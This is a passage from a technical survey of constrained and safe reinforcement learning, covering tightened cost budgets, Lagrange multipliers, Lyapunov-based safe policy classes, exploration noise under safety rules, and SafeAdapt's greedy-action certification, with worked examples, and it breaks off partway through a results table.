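A constraint of this kind needs more than one safety level, so the augmented state contains a profile, with a yes-or-no entry for each condition in the formula and a probability for each part that describes future behaviour. Along with an action, the agent declares a profile for every possible next state. The shield requires each profile to be logically consistent and achievable by some policy, and each declared probability to be no greater than the average of the corresponding probabilities at the next states.

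The last requirement replaces the bound β, and with several risks it can't be reduced to a separate minimum for each. Suppose one action certainly leads to a collision and the only other action certainly leads to a deadlock. If the agent avoids collision with probability a and deadlock with probability b, then a + b is at most 1. If each risk were checked separately, a declaration of 1 and 1 would pass, because each value is achievable alone, but no policy can achieve both. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore use the whole set of achievable profiles in each state, defined by an equation that links it to the sets of the successor states. They report that the resulting algorithm is safe throughout training and optimal among all policies that satisfy the formula.

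## Bounds on the loss from tightened budgets and Lyapunov conditions

Lowering the constraint's budget is a simpler way to build in caution than using a shield, which checks the agent's choices one at a time. For expected-cost limits, a mixing argument bounds how much reward this can lose.

### The basic bound

Let π\* be an optimal policy for an expected-cost budget B. Suppose that some policy π₀ beats the budget by a margin z, so its expected cost is at most B − z. Now tighten the budget by k, where k is at most z. An agent can draw one of the two policies at the start, π₀ with probability k/z and π\* otherwise. Its expected cost is then at most

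(1 − k/z) B + (k/z) (B − z) = B − k,

which meets the tightened budget. The best policy within the tightened budget earns at least as much as this mixture, so

loss ≤ (k/z) (J(π\*) − J(π₀)).

Bai, Bedi and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Concave Utility Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, prove a version of this bound for several limits at once, where π₀ must satisfy every limit with a margin of z. They scale rewards so that no policy earns more than 1 in total and ignore π₀'s reward, which gives a bound of k/z.

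The earlier choice between "risky", "idle" and "careful" attains the bound. With r = 0.7 and a budget of 0.5, the best policy always chooses "careful", and "idle" is 0.5 under the budget. Tightening the budget to 0.4 gives "idle" a weight of 0.2, so the bound is 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14, which equals the loss found earlier.

A policy with a smaller margin can give a better bound if its reward is higher. Suppose the agent also has an action with reward 0.5 and cost 0.3. Its cost is only 0.2 below the budget, so the mixture must give it a weight of 0.5, but the mixture loses only 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 in reward.

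The bound is weak when every strictly safe policy has a small margin and a low reward. If one action has reward 1 and cost 1, and the only other action has reward 0 and cost 0.99, lowering the budget from 1 to 0.995 halves the best reward. No policy is feasible with a budget below 0.99. Most of the results below therefore assume Slater's condition, which requires some policy to have costs strictly below the limits.

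### The price of a unit of budget

Let V(b) be the best reward that a stochastic policy can earn with budget b. Because the agent can mix policies, V is concave: each further unit of budget adds at most as much reward as the one before. A Lagrange multiplier λ for budget B is the slope of a straight line that touches V at B and never falls below it:

V(b) ≤ V(B) + λ (b − B), for every b.

It is the price of a unit of budget, and the same number serves as the weight on cost when the constrained problem becomes an ordinary MDP. Setting b = B − k shows that tightening by k costs at least λk. Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos (2025), in *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints*, derive the same inequality for several limits, with one multiplier for each. Together with the mixing argument, this gives

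λk ≤ loss ≤ (k/z) (J(π\*) − J(π₀)).

The original problem's multiplier is therefore at most (J(π\*) − J(π₀))/z. The loss is also at most k times the multiplier of the tightened problem. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain's bound on the reward lost by replacing a chance constraint has this form.

The change in reward per unit of budget can depend on whether the budget is raised or lowered. In the single decision with r = 0.7, raising the budget slightly lets the agent shift probability from "careful" to "risky", which increases reward by 0.6 per unit. Lowering it slightly forces the agent to shift probability from "careful" to "idle", which reduces reward by 1.4 per unit. Any number from 0.6 to 1.4 is a valid multiplier at this budget.

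If an optimal policy leaves part of the budget unused, the budget's shadow price is zero, and tightening the budget by less than the unused part does not reduce the optimal reward. Such a policy would also be optimal without the budget, because if another policy earned more reward by exceeding it, the agent could mix in a little of that policy, earn more reward, and still meet the budget.

### Why the bound needs stochastic policies

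Suppose an agent chooses once between an action with reward 1 and cost 1 and an action with reward 0 and cost 0. When the expected-cost budget falls from 1 to 0.99, a stochastic agent takes the first action with probability 0.99 and loses 0.01 in expected reward. A deterministic agent can no longer take the first action, so its reward falls from 1 to 0. The mixture used in the proof exists here too, but it is not a deterministic policy.

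In a finite problem with one decision, the best deterministic reward is a step function of the budget. Tightening the budget does not change this reward until the budget falls below the cost of the current best action, and then the reward drops by a whole step. Because an arbitrarily small tightening can cause this drop, no finite rate of loss per unit of budget can describe it.

A richer deterministic class can avoid the problem. In the earlier repeated choice with a discount factor of 0.5, a deterministic agent with a clock can use exactly its budget of 0.99, so it loses only 0.01, as the stochastic agent does. In atomless models, the bound applies in full to deterministic policies.

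Randomisation is not enough for every type of constraint. In the single choice, cutting the budget from 1 to 0.99 has these effects:

| Constraint | Stochastic loss | Deterministic loss |
|---|---|---|
| Expected-cost | 0.01 | 1 |
| Chance, δ = 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Almost-sure | 1 | 1 |

Mixing in a safe policy lowers the average cost but not the cost of the runs on which the agent follows the original policy. Those runs still break the tightened budget under an almost-sure limit. Under a chance constraint, the agent can follow the original policy on at most a tenth of its runs.

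The mixing argument does work if the designer tightens δ instead of the budget, because the violation probability of a mixture is the weighted average of the violation probabilities of its parts. In the two-crossings problem, lowering δ from 0.15 to 0.14 reduces the best reward from 5.2 to 5. Always taking the long way has a margin of 0.15 and a reward of 2, so the loss is at most (0.01/0.15)(5.2 − 2), or about 0.213. The best deterministic policy whose actions can depend on past accidents has a reward of 4.2 at both levels, but its reward would drop to 2 if δ fell below 0.1.

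### Margins when the model is unknown

When the transition probabilities are unknown, a learner must estimate costs from samples. A policy whose estimated cost equals the budget may have a true cost that exceeds it by the estimation error. If the learner lowers the budget by at least that error, the true cost stays within the original limit, and the basic bound caps the resulting loss in reward. Estimation errors typically shrink as 1/√N with N samples, so the margin and the loss can shrink at the same rate, in which case halving the loss takes four times as much data.

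Bai and colleagues build this idea into a primal-dual method, which adjusts the policy and the multipliers together. The learner can query a simulator for a random next state from any state and action. It keeps an estimate of the optimal occupancy measure, plus multipliers for the limits and for the flow equations of the linear program. In each of T rounds, it samples one transition and updates the estimate and the multipliers. After the last round, it averages the occupancy estimates and converts the result into a policy. The margin is proportional to 1/√T.

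They prove that about 1/ε² samples are enough to come within ε of the best reward with zero constraint violation, ignoring logarithmic factors and the size of the model. The earlier zero-violation algorithm in their comparison needs about 1/ε⁵. Without the margin that tightens the limits, their method reaches the same reward at the same 1/ε² rate but may violate each limit by up to ε. For a fixed number of rounds, adding the margin triples the proven bound on the reward error of the averaged occupancy estimate.

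The "zero violation" guarantee concerns the expected constraint value over runs of the learning algorithm, so it would hold even if half of the learned policies exceeded the budget by 0.01 and the other half stayed 0.01 below it. It covers only the final policy, not the simulator queries made during learning, which may include actions with high constraint cost. The margin must also not exceed half of z, so a problem with a small z needs many samples before the guarantee applies.

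The same comparison includes OptPess-PrimalDual, a 2021 algorithm by Liu and co-authors that learns without such a simulator. It still violates the constraints slightly, by an amount of order ε² when its reward is within ε of optimal.

For large or continuous models, *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Bedi and Aggarwal, 2022) applies the margin to policies with a limited set of parameters, such as neural networks, and obtains zero violation with about 1/ε⁴ samples. The reward approaches the optimum only up to an approximation error, which depends on which policies the network can represent and does not vanish with more data. Mixing two such policies may give a policy outside the class, so the basic bound does not apply directly, and the paper uses a separate argument to compare the tightened problem with the original.

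### What strict feasibility costs in data

Buckley and colleagues compare two goals for a learner with a simulator. Under relaxed feasibility, the learned policy may miss each limit by up to ε, while under strict feasibility it must meet every limit. In both cases, its reward must be within ε of the optimum. The guarantees hold with high probability for the learned policy itself, which is stronger than a guarantee on average.

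Their algorithm estimates the transition probabilities and then solves a series of ordinary MDPs in the estimated model, adjusting the multipliers after each one. It returns an equal mixture of the resulting policies. For m limits, S states, A actions and a largest achievable margin z, the sufficient numbers of samples, up to logarithms, are

relaxed: m S A / ((1 − γ)³ ε²),
strict: m³ S A / ((1 − γ)⁵ ε² z²).

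The basic bound helps explain the difference. For strict feasibility, they tighten each limit by ε(1 − γ)z/20. The total reward is at most 1/(1 − γ), so in the true model this tightening lowers the best achievable reward by at most ε/20. But the estimation error must now fit within a margin smaller than ε by a factor of about 1/((1 − γ)z). Because errors shrink as 1/√N, the number of samples N must grow by the square of that factor. With one limit and γ = 0.9, this multiplies the sample bound by 100 when z = 1 and by 10,000 when z = 0.1.

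With a single limit, the dependence on γ and ε matches a 2022 lower bound by Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári for zero violation, which Bai and colleagues cite. With many limits, the factor m³ may be an artefact of the proof. Buckley and colleagues point out that an earlier bound grows only linearly in m, although it depends more strongly on 1/(1 − γ). Their algorithm also requires z or a positive lower bound on it, and they note that z is hard to estimate in practice.

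### Learning from a known safe action

Some learners must stay within the limit from the first step, without a simulator. *Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints* (Pacchiano, Bartlett and colleagues, 2020) studies this in bandit problems, where the agent chooses an action each round and that action does not affect later rounds. The policy's expected cost must be at most B in every round. The agent starts out knowing one safe action with cost c₀ below B.

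In each round, the agent computes a pessimistic cost for every policy, which is its estimated cost plus an allowance for error. It considers only policies whose pessimistic cost is within the budget. With high probability, all of these policies are feasible in every round. They always include the safe action but may exclude the optimal policy.

The basic bound applies here too, with z = B − c₀. Suppose the pessimistic cost of the optimal policy is B + w. A mixture of the optimal policy and the safe action passes the test if the safe action has weight w/(z + w). For z = 0.5 and w = 0.1, this weight is 1/6, so excluding the optimal policy loses at most a sixth of the reward difference between it and the safe action. This bound shrinks as w does.

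The agent also needs an incentive to gather the data that shrinks w. Pacchiano and colleagues therefore add a larger allowance for error to the estimated rewards than to the costs, with a ratio of 1 + 2/z for a finite set of actions. With this allowance, the highest estimated reward in the restricted set is at least the reward of the true optimum. With K actions and T rounds, the average loss per round is of order √(K/T)/z, so halving z quadruples the number of rounds needed for the same guarantee. In a simulation with four actions, the total loss grew as the budget was lowered towards the cost of the safe action.

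Some loss from a small margin is unavoidable. They prove that no algorithm can guarantee a total loss below the order of the larger of √(KT) and 1/z². Over long periods, however, the first term is larger and does not depend on z, so their upper bound may overstate the effect of the margin.

Randomising also makes safe exploration possible. Suppose the budget is 0.5, "idle" has a cost of 0, and a second action has a true cost of 0.4, but the agent knows only that this cost is between 0 and 1. A stochastic agent can safely take the second action with probability 0.5, learn its cost, and eventually take it always. A deterministic agent cannot safely try the action, so it never learns that the action is within budget. Its loss does not shrink with time, even though the optimal policy is deterministic.

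Limiting the cost of a policy is more permissive than limiting the cost of each action it may take. Pacchiano and colleagues note that earlier work on linear bandits limits the cost of each action, and they expect to earn more reward by limiting the cost of the policy instead. Under a per-action limit, the agent in the example could not try the second action even at random.

### Pessimistic and optimistic feasible sets

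*Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment* (Zuo and He, 2025) considers an agent that doesn't know its safety limits, such as a car on roads with unfamiliar rules. The agent must keep the expected total of a safety score above a threshold, but sees only noisy readings of that threshold as it acts. It averages the readings from a window of recent episodes that lengthens over time, so that it can respond to changes and still accumulate data.

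Adding an allowance for error to the estimated threshold gives a pessimistic feasible set, and subtracting it gives an optimistic one. With high probability,

pessimistic set ⊆ true feasible set ⊆ optimistic set.

The best rewards over the three sets follow the same order. The loss from pessimism is therefore at most the best reward over the optimistic set minus the best reward over the pessimistic set. An agent that knew the rest of the model could compute this bound without knowing the true threshold. The allowance shrinks as the inverse square root of the number of readings, so the three sets move closer together.

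The actual algorithm must also learn the transitions, rewards and safety scores. It estimates these optimistically, so it doesn't guarantee zero violation even in its pessimistic mode. In either mode, the total loss in reward and the total violation over T episodes are both at most of order √T, so the averages per episode are at most of order 1/√T. The violation measure adds signed shortfalls, so very safe episodes can offset unsafe ones.

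Zuo and He conclude that pessimistic thresholds reduce violations but also lower reward. Their upper bounds only partly support this. One of the main terms in the reward bound is larger in the pessimistic mode by a factor of at least √(SA), but with a single constraint the violation bounds are nearly the same in both modes. The theorems also assume that some policy strictly satisfies the thresholds in use. This assumption may fail early in learning, when the allowance for error is large.

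### The Lyapunov approach

A single lower budget does not specify where in a run the agent may spend it. Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give each state s its own allowance L(s), which caps the expected cost from there until the run ends. They start from a baseline policy that is known to be feasible. With c(s) for the cost of being in state s, the allowances must satisfy:

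- L(s₀) ≤ B in the starting state, and L is zero once the run has ended;
- L(s) is never negative;
- under the baseline policy, c(s) plus the expected allowance of the next state is at most L(s), in every state.

Control theorists call such a function a Lyapunov function and use it like a store of energy that a system gradually loses. The safe policy class consists of all stationary policies that satisfy the third inequality in place of the baseline:

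c(s) + Σ π(a | s) P(s′ | s, a) L(s′) ≤ L(s), for every s.

The allowance L(s) at each state is at least the current cost plus the expected allowance at the next state. Applying this inequality repeatedly until the run ends shows that the expected total cost is at most L(s₀), and so at most B. The agent can check the inequality one state at a time. Because the inequality is linear in the action probabilities, the class includes stochastic policies.

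The simplest choice for L(s) is the baseline's expected cost from s. This can be very restrictive, because if the baseline never incurs any cost, no other policy in the class may incur any either. To use the rest of the budget, Chow and colleagues add an amount e(s) to the cost of each state and let L(s) be the baseline's expected total of c and e from s.

The two-branch problem shows why the choice of e, the extra amount in each state, matters. Let the bad state cost 1, the budget be 0.5, and the baseline always stop, which ends the run. If e is the same in every state, it can be at most 0.25, since a baseline run has two steps. The allowance is then 0.25 in each branch and 1.25 in the bad state, so the agent may go with probability at most 0.2 in either branch. If going earns 10 in branch 1 and 1 in branch 2, the agent's expected reward is 1.1 instead of 5. If e is instead 1 in branch 1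 and 0 elsewhere, the agent may always go in branch 1, and the class loses no reward. As with saturated shields, the designer must know where using the budget gains the most reward.

### When the Lyapunov class contains an optimal policy

Chow and colleagues prove that some choice of e makes L(s) equal to the expected cost of an optimal policy π\* from each state. Finding it directly would require knowing π\*. They therefore use an upper bound on it,

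e\*(s) = 2 T c_max D(s),

where T bounds the length of a run, c_max is the largest cost of a state, and D(s) is half the sum of the absolute differences between the action probabilities of π\* and the baseline. Let M be the largest expected total cost of any policy from any state. Their theorem guarantees that the class built from e\* contains an optimal policy if, in every state,

e\*(s) ≤ c_max × min{ (B − J_c(baseline)) / (T c_max), (T c_max − M) / (T c_max + M) }.

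The first term in the minimum keeps the extra amounts within the budget that the baseline leaves unspent. In the two-branch problem, T is 3 and D is 1 in branch 1, so e\* is 6 there. The starting allowance would be 3, six times the budget.

A short calculation shows how narrow the condition is. Let Δ be the largest value of D(s). The first term then requires

2 T² c_max Δ ≤ B − J_c(baseline).

But the expected costs of π\* and the baseline can differ by at most T² c_max Δ, because their choices differ with probability at most Δ on each of at most T steps, and a different choice changes the later cost by at most T c_max. If π\* uses the whole budget, the right-hand side above is this difference in cost, so both inequalities can hold only if Δ is zero. The baseline must then be optimal. If π\* leaves part of the budget unused, the Lagrange multiplier on the budget is zero, and π\* would be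 optimal even without the limit.

The theorem therefore guarantees zero loss only when the baseline is optimal or the limit does not reduce the best reward. The condition is sufficient, but the successful choice of e in the two-branch problem shows that it is not necessary. Chow and colleagues propose a linear program that constructs L without knowing π\*, and they measure the resulting performance in small grid worlds.

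Chow and colleagues developed the Lyapunov method as an alternative to two surrogates they call conservative. The stepwise surrogate replaces the limit on total cost with a limit on each state and action, which turns the problem into an MDP with fewer actions. The super-martingale surrogate uses one bound on future cost that holds for all policies, so the bound must cover even the policy with the highest cost. Both keep the agent safe during training, but Chow and colleagues note that it is hard to determine how much reward the surrogates lose.

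The Lyapunov class can allow much more reward than the stepwise surrogate. Suppose an agent chooses ten times between an action with reward 1 and cost 1 and an action with reward 0 and cost 0, with an expected-cost budget of 1. Splitting the budget into a limit of 0.1 per action rules out the rewarding action, so the agent earns nothing. With a baseline that never takes the rewarding action and an extra amount of 0.1 per step, the Lyapunov class lets the agent take it with probability 0.1 each time. The agent's expected total reward is then 1, the most any feasible policy can earn.

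## Policies trained with random actions and deployed without them

A tightened budget leaves room for errors in the estimated costs, but a learner that explores with random actions also needs room for that randomness. If the safety rule applies to the noisy policy, the agent has to keep its usual action some distance from the limit, which excludes feasible deterministic policies whose actions are close to the limit. Some methods remove the noise after training. Whether this recovers the lost reward depends on how the rule shaped the policy during training.

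### Why learners add noise

Policy-gradient methods change a policy's parameters in the direction that increases expected reward. When actions are numbers, such as a steering angle, the policy typically computes a central action μ for each state and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. To decide whether to raise or lower μ, the learner averages

reward × (a − μ) / σ²

over the actions a that it tries. If higher actions earn more, the average is positive and the learner raises μ. Without noise, a always equals μ, so the learner gets no information about neighbouring actions.

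Very small noise makes learning slow. Suppose the reward equals the action, the mean action μ is 0.5, and the noise has standard deviation σ. The gradient estimate averages 1, the correct slope, for every σ, but the variance of a single sample is 27 for σ = 0.1 and 2,502 for σ = 0.01. The learner therefore needs about 93 times as many samples to reach the same precision with the smaller noise.

An optimal policy does not need this Gaussian noise. A finite model with one expected-cost limit has an optimal policy that randomizes in at most one state, between two actions. In atomless models, for any policy there is a deterministic one that matches it. Gaussian noise instead randomizes the action in every state, spreading probability around one central action.

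Gaussian exploration noise is a poor substitute for randomisation that increases reward. Suppose an action a between 0 and 1 earns reward a² and incurs cost a, with an expected-cost budget of 0.5. The best deterministic action, a = 0.5, earns 0.25. Choosing 0 or 1 with equal probability earns 0.5 on average, while a Gaussian centred on 0.5 with σ = 0.1 earns only about 0.26.

### The same noise under three safety rules

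Now let the reward be a again, and let actions up to 0.5 be safe. The best safe deterministic action is 0.5, which earns 0.5. A learner with σ fixed at 0.1 gets different results depending on the rule:

| Rule during training | Best central action | Reward with noise | Reward without noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 5% of actions above 0.5 | 0.336 | 0.336 | 0.336 |
| Gaussian cut off at 0.5, centre at most 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.5 |
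| Expected action at most 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Under the 5% rule, the centre must lie 1.645 standard deviations below the limit. Switching off the noise makes the policy perfectly safe, but its reward stays at 0.336 because training has already lowered the centre. The learner would have to raise the centre again without noise to recover the rest of the reward. A 1% rule would lower the centre to 0.267, and no Gaussian policy satisfies a 0% rule.

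If the learner puts the Gaussian's peak at 0.5 and cuts off everything above it, all actions are safe and their average is 0.5 − σ√(2/π), or about 0.42. The noise still lowers the reward during training, but not once the policy is deployed without it.

The limit on the expected action does not restrict the noise, because actions above 0.5 offset those below. This depends on reward and cost both being linear in the action. If the cost is a² and the expected-cost budget is 0.25, noise adds σ² = 0.01 to the expected cost, so the centre can be at most √0.24, or about 0.49. Once the noise is removed, the policy stays feasible but earns slightly less than 0.5.

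With a cost of 2a − a² and a budget of 0.75, noise instead lowers the expected cost by 0.01. The highest action a deterministic policy can take within the budget is still 0.5, but the noisy policy can raise its centre to 0.51. Removing the noise then raises the cost to 0.76, which exceeds the budget. The deterministic version of a noisy policy can therefore violate an expected-cost limit that the noisy policy meets.

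### Confining random actions to a safe set

Truncating a policy's action distribution is simple when there is one input and one known limit. Gros and Zanon (2019), in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning Using NMPC and Policy Gradients*, study how to do it for systems with several inputs and uncertain dynamics. They assume that each state s has a safe set S(s) of actions after which the system can stay safe with probability one. They require a stochastic policy's support, the set of actions it can produce, to lie inside S(s).

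They start from a deterministic policy based on robust model predictive control. At each step, a controller plans several steps ahead under a range of possible disturbances, carries out the first action and plans again. In the linear version, the construction works as follows:

1. A nominal model predicts the next state, and a polytope W (a many-sided region) contains all possible prediction errors.
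2. Each corner of W gives one model of the future. A fixed linear correction steers each disturbed path back towards the nominal one.
3. The controller chooses the plan with the lowest cost among those that meet the safety constraints under every model. If the constraints are convex, this covers all errors inside W as well.
4. A final constraint requires the plan to end in a region where the linear correction can keep the system safe indefinitely.

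To explore, the agent can draw random actions around the controller's choice until one falls in S(s). In the earlier example with the centre at 0.5, this takes two draws on average. With ten independent inputs, each centred on its own limit, only one draw in 1,024 is safe for all ten.

The learner also needs the probability density of each action. Restricting a distribution to the safe set means dividing its density by the probability of drawing a safe action. That probability changes with the policy's parameters and can be hard to compute when the safe set has an irregular shape. Gros and Zanon therefore propose randomly disturbing the controller's optimisation problem instead, and use interior-point methods to keep the computation manageable.

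If a rule allows no violations, restricting a policy to actions in the safe set S(s) excludes no feasible policy, provided S(s) is exact. For the same reason, the classical shield excludes no feasible policy at a zero risk threshold. In practice, designers use inner approximations of S(s), which exclude some feasible policies. For example, an agent at position 0.4 chooses an action a and moves by a plus an error of up to ±0.1. It must not pass a wall at 1, and it can always back away later, so actions up to 0.5 are safe. If the designer allows for errors of up to ±0.2, the limit falls to 0.4. The best deterministic reward then falls from 0.5 to 0.4, and the reward with cut-off noise falls from 0.42 to 0.32.

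Data can also show that W is too small. Gros and Zanon require every observed prediction error to lie inside W, which restricts the parameters the learner may choose. Meeting this requirement doesn't rule out larger errors later.

### Noise on actions and noise on parameters

*Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Montenegro, Cesani and colleagues, 2025) analyses policies that a learner trains with noise and deploys without it. The paper starts from a deterministic policy with parameters θ, such as the weights of a neural network, and compares two ways of exploring. With action-based exploration, the agent adds fresh noise to its action at every step. With parameter-based exploration, it adds noise to θ before each run and follows the resulting deterministic policy throughout.

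The difference matters for constraints on whole runs. Suppose the agent in the earlier example, with σ = 0.1, acts repeatedly with θ as its central action, and 95% of runs must contain no action above 0.5.

| Steps per run | Highest θ, action noise | Highest θ, parameter noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.336 | 0.336 |
| 10 | 0.243 | 0.336 |
| 100 | 0.172 | 0.336 |

When noise is added to each action, every draw is another chance to exceed the limit, so a longer run needs a larger margin. Parameter noise is drawn once per run, and that draw determines whether the whole run is safe.

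Montenegro and colleagues' own theorems concern expected-cost limits. Building on their earlier results for unconstrained problems, they bound how far the expected reward, and each expected cost, can move when the noise goes:

|change| ≤ L σ √d.

For parameter noise, d is the number of parameters and L limits how fast the expected totals change with θ. For action noise, d is the number of action components, and L limits how fast the totals change with the actions and grows with the length of the run. For a robot with 4 motors and a network of 10,000 parameters, √d is 2 for action noise and 100 for parameter noise, although σ and L mean different things in the two cases. Montenegro and colleagues conclude that action-based exploration may do worse with long runs or many action components, and parameter-based exploration with large networks.

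If the noisy policy meets a budget B, the deployed policy's cost is therefore at most B + Lσ√d. To keep the deployed policy within B, a designer can lower the training budget by Lσ√d. If the policy class allows mixing, the mixing argument for tightened budgets bounds the resulting loss in reward.

The bound can be loose. In the example with cost 2a − a², the slope is at most 2 for actions between 0 and 1, so the bound is 0.2, but the actual change is 0.01. For parameter noise, the same paper also assumes that the slope changes at a rate of at most L₂. Because the noise averages to zero, this assumption gives a second bound of L₂dσ²/2. In the example, where the action is the only parameter, L₂ = 2 and the second bound equals the actual change of 0.01. Because this bound depends on σ², halving small noise can cut the change to a quarter rather than a half.

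The argument does not directly apply to chance constraints. When the cost is 1 for any action above 0.5 and 0 otherwise, a deterministic policy's violation probability jumps from 0 to 1 as its action passes 0.5, so no finite L exists.

### What the convergence theorem assumes

Montenegro and colleagues' algorithm, C-PG, is a primal-dual method that subtracts a penalty of ω‖λ‖²/2, where ‖λ‖ is the length of the vector λ of multipliers. The penalty helps the last policy converge but introduces a bias. Once the algorithm's internal error is at most ε, the expected results are

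reward shortfall ≤ ε + ω‖λ\*‖²/2,
violation of each limit ≤ 4ε + ω‖λ\*‖,

where λ\* holds the multipliers of the original problem. With ‖λ\*‖ = 1 and ω = 0.01, the penalty adds 0.005 to the shortfall and 0.01 to the violation.

To extend the guarantee to the policy without noise, they assume that:

- both the noisy and the deterministic problem have a saddle point;
- a small gradient means that the policy is nearly the best one for the current multipliers, up to a fixed error;
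- expected totals change smoothly with the parameters, and so does the chosen action if the noise is on actions;
- the noise has a smooth density, as Gaussian noise does.

A saddle point pairs a feasible policy π with multipliers λ such that no policy in the class does better once it pays λ for each unit of cost. Payment for an unused part of the budget must be zero. For deterministic policies, this is a strong assumption. An ordinary MDP has a deterministic optimum, so if the class contains one for the priced problem, no stochastic policy does better than π at these prices either. Every feasible stochastic policy π′ under a single budget B then satisfies

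J(π′) ≤ J(π′) + λ(B − J_c(π′)) ≤ J(π).

The deterministic class therefore loses no reward. For a rich enough class, then, the assumption already excludes the problems in which deterministic policies lose reward.

The earlier choice between "risky" and "idle" has no deterministic saddle point, because for any Lagrange multiplier the preferred action either exceeds the cost limit or uses none of it. A stochastic learner can find the optimal policy, which chooses each action with equal probability, but a policy that takes only the most likely action would either violate the limit or earn nothing. In a finite model with expected-cost limits and a feasible deterministic policy, the reward lost by using only deterministic policies is exactly the gap between the best deterministic reward and the optimal value of the Lagrangian dual.

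The theorem does not guarantee this if the policy class is a small neural network, because the network may be unable to represent the best deterministic policy for the penalized problem. C-PG's guarantee covers only the policies that the network can represent.

### How much data the deterministic policy needs

Less noise during training makes the deployed policy more accurate but the gradient estimates less precise, because the bound on their variance grows as 1/σ². The table compares the numbers of samples proven to be sufficient, ignoring logarithmic factors, when ω is proportional to the target error ε. Where the noise is removed for deployment, σ is also proportional to ε. The lower power applies when the gradient condition holds in its strongest form.

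| Method | Samples | Increase when ε halves |
|---|---|---|
| C-PG, deployed with noise | ε⁻⁴ to ε⁻⁶ | 16 to 64 times |
| C-PG, deployed without noise | ε⁻⁶ to ε⁻⁸ | 64 to 256 times |
| D-PGPD, no noise at any stage | ε⁻¹⁸ | 262,144 times |

The error bound for deployment without noise also includes a term proportional to σ/ω, because the largest multiplier the algorithm allows grows as 1/ω. If σ and ω shrink at the same rate, this term stays constant, and Montenegro and colleagues state the result as an error of order ε plus a constant. Making σ proportional to ε² would remove this constant error, but their formula would then require ε⁻⁸ to ε⁻¹⁰ samples. The constant may be pessimistic, since the multipliers in a given problem can be much smaller than the allowed maximum. Montenegro and colleagues also warn that noise as small as the theory recommends may be impractical because it slows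 learning.

Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual (D-PGPD), a method by Rozada, Ding, Marques and Ribeiro for continuous states and actions, learns a deterministic policy directly. It relies on randomness in the environment for exploration, so it may explore too little where the environment has little randomness. According to Montenegro and colleagues, the exact version needs about ε⁻⁶ iterations and a known model. A version with approximate functions keeps this rate if the approximation error is of order ε⁴. The ε⁻¹⁸ figure applies to the version that learns from sampled runs. D-PGPD handles one constraint.

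In experiments on constrained control tasks, Montenegro and colleagues report that C-PG is effective, particularly when they deploy the policy without noise. They also compare its action-based version with two earlier primal-dual methods in a grid world with walls. Each run has 100 steps, the limit on average cost is 0.2, and the policy has 196 parameters, one for each state-action pair. All methods train for 3,000 iterations with batches of 10 runs. C-PG reaches the goal with fewer runs in total because the other two methods also need value estimates for every state and every state-action pair, which takes more than 196 additional runs per iteration. This comparison uses stochastic policies over a few discrete actions, so it does not measure the effect of removing Gaussian noise.

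### Certifying the most likely action

With discrete actions, an agent can explore by sampling from its policy's probabilities, then always take the most likely action once deployed, which is called greedy deployment. *SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) applies its safety rule to greedy deployment, for an agent that has learned a source task safely and must adapt to another task while staying safe on the source task.

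A designer labels an action unsafe if it has any chance of leading directly to an unsafe state. A state with at least one unsafe action is called safety-critical, and the policy's most likely action there must be safe. This condition jumps between true and false as the probabilities change, so gradient methods cannot use it directly. SafeAdapt replaces it with a smooth condition, which requires the total probability of a state's n safe actions to exceed n/(n + 1).

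This is enough because the safe actions' average probability, which is the total divided by n, exceeds 1/(n + 1), so at least one safe action has a probability above 1/(n + 1). The unsafe actions' probabilities add up to less than 1/(n + 1), so each unsafe action is less likely than that safe one.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. With two safe and two unsafe actions, the threshold is 2/3:

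| Safe actions | Unsafe actions | Safe total | Most likely action | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.1 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.5 | safe | no |
| 0.25, 0.25 | 0.4, 0.1 | 0.5 | unsafe | no |
| 0.6, 0.1 | 0.15, 0.15 | 0.7 | safe | yes |

The policy in the top row is safe under greedy deployment, but SafeAdapt excludes it. The total probability of the safe actions does not distinguish it from the policy in the row below. No lower threshold would work for every state with two safe actions, because two safe actions with probability 0.33 each have a total of 0.66, yet a single unsafe action with probability 0.34 is the most likely. Anisimov and colleagues also show that a policy can become less safe as its safe total rises. Changing the probabilities of two safe actions from 0.45 and 0.15 to 0.38 and 0.23 raises their total from 0.60 to 0.61, but the unsafe action, whose probability falls from 0.40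 to 0.39, becomes the most likely.

This exclusion doesn't have to reduce reward. The policies in the top and bottom rows take the same action when deployed, provided the safe actions are in the same order. More generally, an agent can keep its most likely action and raise that action's probability until the state passes. Anisimov and colleagues do this by lowering a temperature, which makes the probabilities more extreme. As the temperature approaches zero, the smooth condition agrees with the exact one wherever there is no tie. In the top row, a temperature of 1/3 cubes the probabilities and rescales them, giving a safe total of about 0.675, which passes.

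Other parts of the method can exclude different greedy behaviour:

- The designer's labels rule out an action even if its risk is tiny.
- SafeAdapt uses a single threshold for all states, based on the largest number of safe actions in any of them. If one state has three safe actions, the threshold is 3/4 everywhere, including in states with one safe action, where 1/2 would be enough.
- The rule covers every safety-critical state, even those the agent never visits.
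- SafeAdapt certifies a box of parameter values around the original policy. It checks the box by passing ranges of values through the network, and these ranges become looser in deeper networks. Safe policies outside the box are unavailable.

During adaptation, the learner can use an ordinary policy-gradient method and, after each update, move any parameter that has left the box back to the nearest edge. Each resulting policy is safe on the source task when deployed greedily. If the agent instead sampled its actions from the policy, it could choose an unsafe action with probability up to 1/(n + 1), which is almost half when only one action is safe.

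Anisimov and colleagues test the method in two kinds of grid world. In Frozen Lake, the agent must reach a goal without falling through holes in the ice, and in Poisoned Apple it must collect safe apples and avoid poisoned ones. They compare SafeAdapt with unconstrained retraining:

| Environment | New-task reward, unconstrained | New-task reward, SafeAdapt | Source-task critical states safe, unconstrained | Source-task critical states safe, SafeAdapt |
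|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake, standard 4×4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 88% | 100% |
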